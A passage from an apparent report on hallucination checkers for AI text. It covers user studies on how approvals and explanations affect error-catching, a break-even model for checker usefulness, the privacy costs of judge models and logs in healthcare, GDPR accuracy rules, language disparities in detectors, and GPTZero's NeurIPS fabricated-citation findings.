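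Flags can have a far stronger effect when they show the reader what is wrong. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that checks claims about visits to an online shop. In one of two experiments, 90 people rated ten claims, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third of the participants saw no explanation and rated the wrong claims 1.63 on average. Another third saw each wrong claim in red, next to the calculation that exposed the problem, and rated the wrong claims −2.17 on average. For correct claims, the explanations raised the average from 1.11 to 2.79.

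A checker should have this effect on its users, but the tool in this experiment flagged every wrong claim by design, so nobody saw a wrong claim that it had approved. People who give approved claims nearly the maximum score might well score a wrongly approved claim as highly, unless the calculation beside it revealed the mistake. The experiment shows how useful correct verdicts can be, but it can't measure the harm from wrong approvals.

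### Errors that readers stop catching

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured which AI answers people accepted by asking 162 people to judge 15 short answers about conservation articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, and a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs. The third read that "A different AI will check the answer" and then saw an explanation from a language model.

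Irons and colleagues report the acceptance rates, accuracy and times in the table below. The share of errors caught is calculated from the acceptance rate, the accuracy and the share of answers that were wrong (30%).

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | Errors caught (estimate) | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 46 seconds |
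| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 25 seconds |

Although the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, the third group did badly at finding errors. Of every 100 answers, it accepted nearly all of the 70 right ones but also about 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Its members were as sure of their judgements as everyone else. A deployer who tracked only the share of correct decisions could easily conclude that the AI explanation had saved time with almost no loss of accuracy.

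The explanation also raised trust in the AI that had written the answers, to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among people who had the article. Yet people trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. An apparent check seems to have increased trust in the system being checked, rather than in the check.

However, the "different AI" was a poor checker. The researchers had prompted it to justify each answer, and it only sometimes flagged a wrong one. The people who saw its explanations also could not read the article. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people have an unreliable approval instead of the source, and people who had both might catch more errors.

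An approval can mislead even when it is correct, because a document may support a claim in one place and contradict it in another. In *ETRACER*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to decide whether to include each sentence of an AI answer unchanged. The source documents both supported and contradicted some of the sentences, and the right decision was to leave those out.

People left out 27.9% of these sentences when they had only the documents, 23.4% with green highlights on the supporting evidence, and 51.9% with red highlights on the contradicting evidence as well. Human annotators had chosen the passages, so these results don't depend on how well the researchers' tool works.

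The benefit of adding red highlights is well established for a study of this size. Chu and colleagues preregistered the comparison with green highlights alone, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The drop from 27.9% to 23.4% with green highlights alone was not statistically significant, so their suggestion that these highlights make the evidence look complete and stop people from searching for conflicts remains only a possibility. Some groundedness checkers show only supporting citations, which can't be relied on to help readers notice a conflict.

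One-sided explanations have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people AI answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58.0% when an explanation defended the answer, and 46.9% when an explanation argued both for and against it.

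Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest without an explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the increase was much larger for right answers, from 60.4% to 74.0%.

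Each group had only 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of four points could easily be chance. As in the study by Chu and colleagues, people judged best when they could also see what counted against a claim.

### What people infer from the absence of a flag

Many products mark only suspect statements, which leaves readers to guess what an unmarked one means. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) described the risk in a study of news headlines. Warnings on some false headlines made people less likely to believe those headlines, but slightly more likely to believe false headlines without a warning, as if somebody had checked them and found nothing wrong. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, because an unmarked headline could then be one that nobody had checked.

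A hallucination detector could have the same effect on sentences it missed or never examined. If it flags two sentences in an answer of twenty, the reader sees that it is working and may conclude that the other eighteen are accurate. But if the detector stopped after ten claims, as HallDetect does, it never examined some of those eighteen.

An uncertain verdict can also make a false claim more believable. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false, and gave some participants fact checks from ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and gave unsure answers for the other two. People who saw those unsure answers were about 9 percentage points more likely to believe the two headlines than people who saw no fact checks.

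ChatGPT did much worse on true headlines. It labeled three as true, four as false and the other 13 as uncertain. Belief in the four it labeled false fell by about 13 points. Overall, its fact checks did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, while human-written fact checks improved this by 18 points.

DeVerna and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of a checker sold today. People's reactions may change more slowly. ChatGPT judged none of the false headlines true, so the experiment, like that of Law and colleagues, could not show how people react to a false claim that the checker has approved, the error that matters most for false reassurance.

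### Whether a general warning helps

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the answer may be wrong. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 419 people, who rated the accuracy of genuine, slightly false and wildly false AI answers. Half of them saw a notice with every answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

On a five-point scale, the warning lowered the average rating for slightly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and for wildly false ones from 2.56 to 2.30. The rating for genuine answers barely changed, from 3.98 to 4.00. The warning therefore made people a little better at telling the answers apart, without making them more suspicious of genuine ones.

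But Nahar and colleagues asked about accuracy after every answer, which already encourages people to look for mistakes. Someone who wants a quick reply from a customer-service chatbot has no such prompt. The answers in the experiment also had no sign of approval, so the result doesn't show whether a warning would still work beside a green tick.

The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* is less encouraging. It reports that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers have tried. In one experiment it covers, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

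More specific information seems to work better. In another study in the review, people found more errors after reading a description of where an AI system tended to fail. A deployer could, for example, tell readers that a checker often misses a changed digit or a detail that the source never mentions. Readers would then know what to recheck, which the warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell them.

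### When a checker leaves readers with fewer errors

A checker may still be worthwhile even if its approvals make people less careful, because it removes errors before anyone reads the text. Whether it leaves readers better off depends on how many errors it catches and how much less carefully they read.

Suppose readers without a checker catch a share $h$ of the errors in a text. The share that gets past them is $1 - h$. Now add a checker that misses a share $m$ of the errors, and assume that the deployer corrects everything it flags. Readers who know about the checker catch a share $h'$ of the errors that remain. The share that gets past both is $m(1 - h')$, so the checker reduces the number of errors if

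$$m(1 - h') < 1 - h$$

Suppose readers catch 30% of errors on their own, but only 10% in text that a checker has approved. Without a checker, 70 of every 100 errors remain. A checker with a 14% miss rate, like Zhou and Lin's panel on its control set, lets 14 through. Readers catch one or two of those, which leaves about 13. The checker has removed most of the errors, even though readers have become much less careful.

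If a checker misses 80 of 100 errors, readers catch eight of those, leaving 72. That is two more than with no checker. With these readers, the break-even miss rate is 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 78%. Most checkers miss far fewer errors than that, but LettuceDetect flagged only 17 of 100 answers with a reversed statement. On errors of that kind, it would leave slightly more uncaught than if there were no checker.

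Careful readers would lose more by relying on approvals, because they catch more errors on their own. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article caught about 74% of errors. The table compares readers like them with the less careful readers in the example, on the assumption that approvals would reduce the 74% to 20%.

| Share of errors the checker misses | Errors left per 100 if readers go from catching 30% to 10% | Errors left per 100 if readers go from catching 74% to 20% |
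|---|---|---|
| No checker | 70 | 26 |
| 14% | 13 | 11 |
| 23% | 21 | 18 |
| 40% | 36 | 32 |
| 80% | 72 | 64 |

GauntletScore had a miss rate of 40% on the expert questions in ExpertQA. At that rate, a checker would halve the number of errors that reach the less careful readers but increase the number that reach the careful ones from 26 to 32. A checker that helps the users of a public chatbot could therefore do harm in an office where people already compare each answer with its source.

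In the worst case, readers stop checking altogether and $h'$ is zero. The checker then helps only if it catches more errors by itself than the readers used to. A deployer who knows the checker passes this test doesn't need to know how complacent readers will become.

The AI explanation in the study by Irons and colleagues fails the basic test by a wide margin. People who saw it missed about 60% of the errors, while people who had the article missed 26%. This comparison doesn't require separate values for $m$ and $h'$, because the 60% already includes both the explanation's failures and its readers' failures.

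The formula assumes, among other things, that somebody acts on every flag. In the study by Chu and colleagues, people still included nearly half of the conflicting sentences when the contradiction was shown to them in red. If readers ignored 48% of flags, the checker with a 14% miss rate would leave about 54 errors per 100 instead of 13. That is still better than 70, but much of the benefit is lost. Deployers who correct the text before anyone reads it avoid this problem, but they have to make sure their corrections are right.

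The errors a checker misses may also be unusually hard for people to spot. So $h'$ should be measured on errors the checker actually missed, because easier ones would make readers look more alert than they will be in practice. The formula also treats every error as equally harmful and leaves out true statements that the checker wrongly flags or deletes.

The examples also assume that the amount of AI text stays the same. A company that trusts its checker might use AI for work that people used to do. In the first example, the checker cuts the number of errors from 70 to 13, so the total would return to 70 if the company published about 5.4 times as much AI text.

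The most important assumption is about what counts as an error, because $m$ has so far covered only unsupported claims. A groundedness checker approves falsehoods that come from the source, so it misses nearly all of them, and if readers pay less attention, more of them get through. If readers go from catching 30% of falsehoods to catching 10%, a checker that misses 14% of unsupported claims does more harm than good once about three-quarters of falsehoods come from the sources. That could happen on a news topic where most of the available pages repeat the same false story.

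Omissions cause the same problem. They made up 77% of the major errors in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, so a checker that caught 86% of the hallucinations would still miss about 80% of the major errors as a whole:

$$0.77 + 0.23 \times 0.14 \approx 0.80$$

If clinicians using the checker went from catching 30% of major errors to 10%, about 72 of every 100 major errors would go uncaught, compared with 70 without the checker. If they stayed as alert as before, only about 56 would go uncaught. The case for using the checker on clinical notes therefore depends heavily on whether clinicians keep reading for what is missing.

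A deployer can test whether readers take an approval as a guarantee by planting known errors in practice documents, including omissions and false statements taken from a faulty source. One group of readers would work with the checker and another without it, and the deployer would count the errors each group let through. The test should last for weeks, because people may become less careful as they get used to a tool that is usually right. The experiments so far have been much too short to show this. Participants typically spent about six minutes on Warren and colleagues' experiment and 38 minutes on Chu and colleagues'.

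## Privacy and the data a checker must read

A deployer can test a checker on invented documents, but in daily use the checker has to read what real people write. In medicine, the reference text may be a patient's records.

### One check, step by step

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot. A woman with epilepsy writes that her period is late and asks whether to keep taking her tablets. The software retrieves her medication list and her last clinic letter, and a language model writes: "Your record shows that you take valproate, which can harm an unborn baby. Do not stop taking it suddenly. Call the clinic today."

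The hospital sends this answer to a judge, a second language model that looks for unsupported claims. The judge finds valproate in the medication list but nothing in either document about pregnancy, so the software searches the web for "valproate pregnancy risk". A monitoring service then stores the whole exchange with the verdict.

| Who | What they receive | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The question and the answer | That she may be pregnant, which she may have told nobody else |
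| The company running the chatbot's model | The question, both records and the answer | Her illness, her medication, the possible pregnancy, and her name if the records include it |
| The company running the judge | The same text | The same things |
| The search company | The search terms, sent from the hospital's server | That someone there asked about valproate in pregnancy, or much more if the search quotes her message |
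| The company storing the log | All of the above, and the verdict | Everything, for as long as it keeps the log |

One company may fill several of these roles, but a hospital may want a different company's model as the judge. Langfuse, which makes software for logging and evaluating AI applications, warns in its guide *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* that a judge can share blind spots with the model it is judging, especially if both come from the same family. To get a more independent check, the hospital may therefore have to show the records to one more company.

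The guide also shows how checking increases what the log contains. In Langfuse's software, a judge attached to one logged step receives only the data recorded on that step, so a groundedness check works only if the retrieved records are there too. While an engineer sets up the judge, the software shows a preview of its instructions filled in with real data from the past 24 hours. The software also logs each run of the judge, which creates a second copy of the woman's question. Langfuse (2025) turned this logging on automatically so that customers could verify what the judge had received. If the judge flags the answer, Langfuse recommends sending it to a human reviewer when the stakes are high, and treats it as a candidate for the company's test data.

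All of this can happen after the day she writes. *Run evaluators on historical observations* (Wochinger, 2026) describes a setting called "Also run on past observations", and its demonstration scores conversations from the previous 30 days. The woman could have asked her question before the hospital planned to check its chatbot.

### From checking answers to watching people

People tell chatbots things they tell few others. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed their health. Human auditors could read only a small fraction of such conversations, but software doesn't have that limit. The scribe company Tortus has already run its detectors on more than 500,000 consultations.

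The same software can be used to assess the person who asked the question. Langfuse lets customers write their own instructions for the judge, so a hospital could replace "Do the records support this answer?" with "Does this patient seem likely to complain?" and run it over last month's conversations. An employer could use the same method on a staff chatbot's conversations to look for employees who might be pregnant. Neither would need to collect new data, and the people in the conversations wouldn't notice. A company might start with honest quality control and gradually come to do this by adding questions that each look reasonable.

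Companies also use stored conversations for other purposes. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI pays people to read users' chats and rate the replies. The reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows roughly where the person lives. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but lets them see some of it for work on personalisation.

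Logs can also leak. In March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land recounts. Courts can demand logs too, and the privacy policy of Aduvera, which sells a medical scribe, reserves the right to disclose information in response to a court order or a lawful government request. Where abortion is a crime, a log showing that a woman thought she was pregnant could become evidence against her. If patients come to expect that their logs may be disclosed, some will leave things out, and the chatbot will give worse answers because it has less information. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that patients and practitioners already have privacy concerns about AI recording in mental health care.

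Deployers can reply that the provider already holds the text. The chatbot's model had to read the question and the records to write the answer. If a second program on the same computer reads them and then discards them, nobody learns anything new, and the patient gets a safer answer.

The reply seems right for a check of that kind. It doesn't cover a judge run by another company, or a reviewer who reads text that had only been stored on a server. It also fails if checking causes the text to be kept longer. A rival product from LangChain keeps live conversations longer when an evaluator runs on them, unless the customer opts out.

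Holding data for one purpose doesn't settle whether a company may use it for another. In *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, tells them to set a specific purpose for each stage of a generative AI system's life. By the same reasoning, a hospital that keeps conversations to answer patients should state separately that it also uses them to audit its chatbot. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must inform people before it passes their data on, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. Reporters asked OpenAI where it had told users that humans might read their chats. According to Constantin, it didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page.

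### When privacy prevents checking

Deleting data promptly meets many of these objections, but it can make errors impossible to find. The best-known example is Nabla, whose AI scribe uses a modified version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that Whisper sometimes made up whole sentences. When transcribing one recording, not from Nabla, it invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". More than 30,000 clinicians were using Nabla's tool, and nobody could compare its transcripts with what patients had said, because Nabla erased the audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that people can't catch errors if the ground truth is taken away.

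Nabla (2024) replied two days later that it had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of medical conversations to suppress such inventions. Its software also splits each note into single facts and checks them against the transcript and the patient's context. This groundedness check covers only the step from transcript to note, not the earlier step from audio to transcript. If the transcription program adds a drug that nobody mentioned, checking the note against the transcript won't catch it.

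Nabla relies on the clinician to catch that kind of error, since the clinician reviews the note shortly after seeing the patient. The company says that nearly 10,000 physicians had given feedback and that hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue". This is somewhat reassuring, but physicians can report only the errors they notice. Finding out how many they miss would require comparing notes with recordings.

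The company had a serious reason for deleting audio. It wrote that storing every recording would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve, and that clinicians overwhelmingly agreed. Some patients share these concerns. Burke and Schellmann interviewed Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker who refused to sign a form that would have let her child's doctor share audio of the appointment with technology companies.

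Under the 2024 policy, clinicians could store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Nabla still stores no audio by default, according to its *Trust Center*. It also deletes transcripts and notes from its systems after 14 days unless the customer sets another period. The note remains in the patient's medical record, but a patient who finds a mistake in it two months later may have no transcript or recording to check it against.

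Information about average performance has improved. MedOne Systems' *IRM Requirements* (2026) summarises a November 2025 document in which Nabla puts its scribe's average accuracy at 95% and acknowledges that a randomised trial "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies. A customer can use this information to decide whether to buy the product, but it can't help a doctor decide whether a patient really mentioned a particular drug.

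Other scribes handle recordings differently. Nextvisit stores audio for 30 days when a visit is recorded in its app and doesn't store audio from live transcription, according to *How Long Is Recorded Audio Stored?* NHS England suggests that clinicians tell patients the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. Keeping the recording until then is better than deleting it before the check, but it doesn't help a clinician who checks the notes from memory. Storing recordings for a month would also let an auditor replay a few visits and count the errors in notes that clinicians had signed off.

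### Accuracy and minimisation in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, to be accurate. It also requires data minimisation, under which an organisation uses only the personal data it needs for its purpose. An organisation that deploys a hallucination detector therefore has to read enough data to find false statements about people, but no more than it needs to find them.

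The European Data Protection Supervisor asks for both accuracy and data minimisation in the same document. Its advice is for EU institutions, whose own regulation contains the same two principles. To keep data accurate, they should regularly monitor what their AI systems produce, with human oversight, and reconsider using a system that can't stay accurate. To minimise data, they should avoid processing personal data indiscriminately and first find out whether synthetic or anonymised data would do.

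In one of its examples, an institution uses AI to summarise job applications, and somebody manually verifies each summary against the candidate's documents. If that person already handles the applications, the check gives nobody new access to the candidate's data. Like any full human review, this is realistic only for small volumes.

In separate guidance on managing the risks of AI, the EDPS (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "accuracy". Engineers use the word for how often a system is right, while the law requires each piece of personal data to be free of factual error. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time can therefore still break the rule in the remaining 1%. A groundedness checker doesn't test for legal accuracy. If the clinic letter in the example belonged to another patient, the checker would approve an answer that attributed that patient's illness to the woman.

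noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, has filed two complaints that apply the accuracy rule to hallucinations. The first, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied that it couldn't prevent the error. The second, from March 2025, concerned ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. In *AI hallucinations*, noyb argues that this mixture of invented crimes and identifiable personal details clearly broke the law.

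Neither complaint is known to have led to a decision. Austria's regulator passed the first to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and noyb's page on the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025. The Irish regulator also took over the Norwegian complaint, which noyb listed as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it. In October 2026, Jansen asked in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data at all. Jansen's answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If a regulator decided that such statements fall outside the definition, the accuracy rule wouldn't apply to them.

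To check the claim about the Norwegian man, a checker with web access would have had to send his name and the accusation to a search company, which would itself have reduced his privacy. It should then have found no such conviction and flagged the claim. Most people would probably accept that loss of privacy to have such a claim flagged, but the man would have had no say in the decision.

Other cases have done little to settle the law. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint against OpenAI, about access to personal data rather than accuracy, that ended after 19 months. OpenAI explained that it could search its training data for an identifier such as an email address but couldn't find every mention of a person. The regulator treated the matter as resolved when the complainant raised no further objection. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI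 €15 million in 2024 over its handling of ChatGPT, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts this as the only fine, which leaves none in force.

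Regulators continue to expect both accuracy and minimisation. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines on collecting web pages to train generative AI. According to Europrivacy's summary, developers should use reliable sources, record when they collected each page, validate the data before training and take steps to minimise it. This first version was open for comment until 30 October (PPC Land, 2026). The guidelines concern training, so a hospital could apply them to its judge only by analogy.

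The Irish regulator may have more influence through the advice it gives companies before they launch a product. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on five years of this work. Its chapter of observations on AI has a section on data minimisation but none on accuracy. This is weak evidence of the regulator's priorities, but a company reading the chapter would find more help with limiting the data it collects than with checking accuracy.

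### What each remedy costs

Running the judge on the deployer's own computers gives the most complete protection. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a model that runs this way for a related task, judging whether chatbots respond safely to people in psychological distress. It needs only a single Mac with 48 GB of memory, which a hospital could easily afford. The paper argues that keeping the transcript on site is safer than removing names and sending it out, because there is no transfer to secure and no outsider receives identifying details that the removal missed.

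Checking text locally can reduce accuracy. Small models did badly when a single "not" reversed a statement. GauntletScore, which combines models from different companies, approved fewer unsupported claims than one of those models alone. A hospital that refused to send text to several companies would lose that kind of improvement. Local checking also does not guarantee privacy. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines software for running language models at home and finds that confidentiality also depends on how the software copies and stores prompts, and on whether other programs can reach them.

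Checking only on request, as Google did with Gemini's double-check button, lets users decide whether their conversations are sent to a judge. But people ask for a check when they already have doubts, and the most dangerous errors raise none. The deployer also learns little about its overall error rate, since the checked answers are not a random sample.

Sampling gives a much better estimate of the error rate. Langfuse suggests that judging 5 to 10% of traffic is usually enough to see a trend, mainly to save money. The cost falls on the people outside the sample. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day and invents a dose in two of them, a 5% sample will include one of the bad answers about every ten days, by which time roughly 20 patients have received one. Sampling also protects regular users less than it seems to. Someone who has 20 conversations faces a

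$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

chance that the judge reads at least one of them. A deployer could lower that by sampling people instead of conversations, so that most users are never in the sample at all.

Redacting names and other identifying details before the text goes to the judge can remove the error the judge is meant to catch. In Microsoft's example, an answer calls the patient Kevin when the source has Jane. If both names are replaced with "[NAME]", the answer matches its source. Consistent labels, such as "Person 1" for Jane and "Person 2" for Kevin, would preserve the mismatch. Exact dates and ages need similar care.

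Redaction programs miss things as well. OpenAI acknowledges, in a description that Constantin cites, that its privacy filter can overlook uncommon identifiers. Details that are harmless separately, such as a rare illness, a small town and a job, can identify somebody when combined. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can find the details in a message that its sender's policy says to hide. The best commercial model scored 75.4, and the best model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card scored 24.2. A hospital that wants good redaction may thus have to send an outside company the unredacted text it was trying to protect. Even well-redacted text may count as personal data for some of those who hold it. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, notes in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that whether data are anonymous can vary from one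 organisation to another.

If the deployer keeps nothing after the check, its own copy of the conversation cannot later be leaked, reused or demanded in court. The judge can still catch errors during the check, so this remedy reduces accuracy less than the others do. But it weakens oversight, because nobody can later find out whether the judge was right, rerun old conversations through a better one, or settle a dispute about what the chatbot told a patient.

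The hospital in the example could combine several of these. It could run the judge on its own computers before the patient sees the answer, limit web searches to general terms such as "valproate pregnancy risk", and delete the text after the check. With permission, it could keep a small sample of conversations for 30 days so that a clinician can review the judge's verdicts, though patients who agree may differ from those who refuse. Recording which leaflet or guideline each answer relied on, and for which patient, would also help. That short record is still sensitive, but it would let the hospital contact the affected patients if a leaflet turned out to give 50 mg instead of 5 mg.

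## Who bears a checker's errors, and what is owed to people it flags

If a hospital's checker misses more invented doses in Urdu than in English, patients who write in Urdu face more risk, and an error rate averaged over all patients won't show this. Checkers can also harm writers, since a false flag on a person's article can damage their career, while one on a chatbot's sentence wastes only a little of the reader's time.

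### Differences between languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked four language models questions such as "What is the capital of Irion County?" in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They measured how well several detectors could pick out the wrong answers.

The best detectors use the models' internal states. When the researchers trained one separately for each language, its performance dropped fairly little outside English. On the questions about capitals, its average AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.79 in English, about 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu. On academic subjects, the drop in Bengali was larger, at 18 to 22%.

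Training only on English lowered AUROC by 19 to 38% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, depending on the task. In the worst case, Urdu questions about official languages, it dropped from 0.84 to about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss on the capitals questions, so developers can fix much of this if somebody collects training examples in these languages.

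Part of the gap may come from the test itself. GPT-4o-mini translated the questions about capitals, countries and official languages, and got roughly one in ten wrong. The simple text matching used to grade answers was also less accurate outside English.

The detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026) also varied by language, scoring about 98% in English on one standard test, 96% in French and 76 to 78% in Amharic. According to the paper, the Amharic scores are lower because the underlying models have little knowledge in that language, so their internal states contain less for a detector to use. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, made synthetic training data for 215 languages but trained classifiers for only 30, all European. Their classifiers flagged more hallucinations in Icelandic than in English, but some of those flags could be the classifiers' errors.

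Even a detector that worked equally well in every language would protect people unequally, because the models it checks make more mistakes in some languages. In the study by Datta and colleagues, the strongest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, correctly answered 86% of the questions about capitals in English and about 31% in Urdu. Suppose a detector approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in both languages. Out of 1,000 English answers, it approves 688 right ones and 28 wrong ones, so about 4% of its approvals are wrong. Out of 1,000 Urdu answers, it approves 248 right ones and 138 wrong ones, so about 36% are wrong. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because most people ask about less obscure things and newer models know more. But a deployer that publishes one figure for all languages for how often its approvals are wrong will mislead its Urdu readers.

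Performance also varies by topic, but Kaman found only a small weakness on emotionally loaded words. The language model's own confidence, one of the three signals in Kaman's detector, had an AUROC of 0.623 on these words and 0.654 on neutral ones. The difference would still disadvantage people who ask about bereavement or abuse.

None of these results covers dialects. A deployer whose users write Nigerian English or Swiss German would have to run its own test.

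### One threshold for two groups

Most products apply the same threshold to everybody. Suppose a checker's scores are less confident in Bengali and so bunch towards the middle. The table uses invented figures for 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims in each language.

| | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims flagged, threshold 0.7 | 10 | 40 |
| Unsupported claims approved, threshold 0.7 | 10 | 15 |
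| Supported claims flagged, threshold 0.5 | 3 | 15 |
| Unsupported claims approved, threshold 0.5 | 20 | 40 |

With a threshold of 0.7, Bengali writers get four times as many false flags as English writers. The deployer could lower the threshold to 0.5 for Bengali alone, which would cut their false flags from 40 to 15. But the checker would then approve 40 of the 100 unsupported Bengali claims, compared with 10 in English.

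Within the Bengali group, the threshold determines who bears the checker's errors. A student whose essay is checked is better off with a threshold of 0.5, while a patient who reads the hospital chatbot's answers is better off with 0.7.

Kaman recommends adjusting a detector's scores on a small labelled sample from the system where it will run. A deployer could do the same for each language. This makes a given score mean the same thing across languages, but it doesn't make the checker better at telling correct claims from hallucinated ones.

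### Who chooses the reference texts

A checker that reads Bengali perfectly can still make errors on Bengali text if it has no suitable sources to check it against. A true statement about a large London hospital will match dozens of web pages, but one about a village clinic that opened last month may match none, and many checkers will flag it. Citation checkers have the same weakness. GPTZero's citation checker searches the web and databases such as Google Scholar, PubMed and CrossRef, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026). A historian who cites letters in an archive, or a scholar who cites a regional journal that none of these index, will get more false flags than someone who cites well-known English papers.

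The deployer usually chooses the reference texts and may have an interest in the result. Suppose a company that makes heaters runs a chatbot and checks its answers against the company's own manuals. A customer asks whether the heaters are safe, and the chatbot mentions that several people have sued over burns. The manuals don't mention the lawsuits, so the checker removes a true and important sentence.

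*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) offers a way to sort such harms by representation, participation, the distribution of benefits and burdens, and credibility. An overall accuracy figure covers none of these. For a hallucination detector, representation concerns whose knowledge is in the reference texts, and participation concerns who had a say in choosing them. The benefits and burdens are the error rates for each group. Credibility is harmed when a reader sees a flag and trusts the writer less.

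Deployers can address this problem without changing the checker. The heater company could publish its list of reference texts and let customers propose additions, such as court records. It could also label the sentence "not mentioned in our documents" instead of "unsupported" or "false". The wording matters to the person who wrote the claim, because a missing mention may only mean that nobody gave the checker the right document.

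### The fabricated citations at NeurIPS

The best-documented case of a checker used on human authors comes from GPTZero, a Canadian company known for detecting AI-written text. It also sells Hallucination Check, which looks up a document's references. In Shmatko, Adam and colleagues' *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, the company reports running it on 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 accepted papers. A GPTZero employee then checked every flag by hand.

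The report lists 100 citations that the company considers confirmed hallucinations. Some are beyond dispute, such as a reference whose author is "Firstname Lastname". Ansari used GPTZero's notes to classify the 100 citations, counting 66 as complete inventions and 27 as real references with corrupted details.

The published cases involve 51 papers, since the table lists its 100 citations under 51 titles. The report gives 51 in one place and 53 in another, The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives 51, and Ansari gives 53. Of the 51 papers, 22 had one such citation, 25 had two, and the remaining four had 28 between them.

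GPTZero named every paper, which identifies the authors, and published a chart of their institutions. The chart counts all of a paper's hallucinated citations toward each institution with an author on it, so one paper with many of them can put a university near the top. The Decoder notes that the largest number came from one paper at New York University.

Shmatko and colleagues state that hallucinated citations are grounds for rejecting or revoking a paper under NeurIPS policy. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, adds that hiring and tenure often depend on such publications.

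The conference's board replied to Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. This is a fair point about the research, but it doesn't excuse the references, because a reader who looks for the cited evidence won't find it.

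Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, argues that checking citations is a different kind of problem from detecting AI-written text, which critics have often attacked for false accusations. A citation checker tests whether the cited work exists, which can be verified. Tian is right, and this makes a flag much easier to contest, since an author can answer it with a link. GPTZero's own results also suggest that the two problems are separate, because the paper with the most hallucinated citations (13) had no mark for AI-written text.

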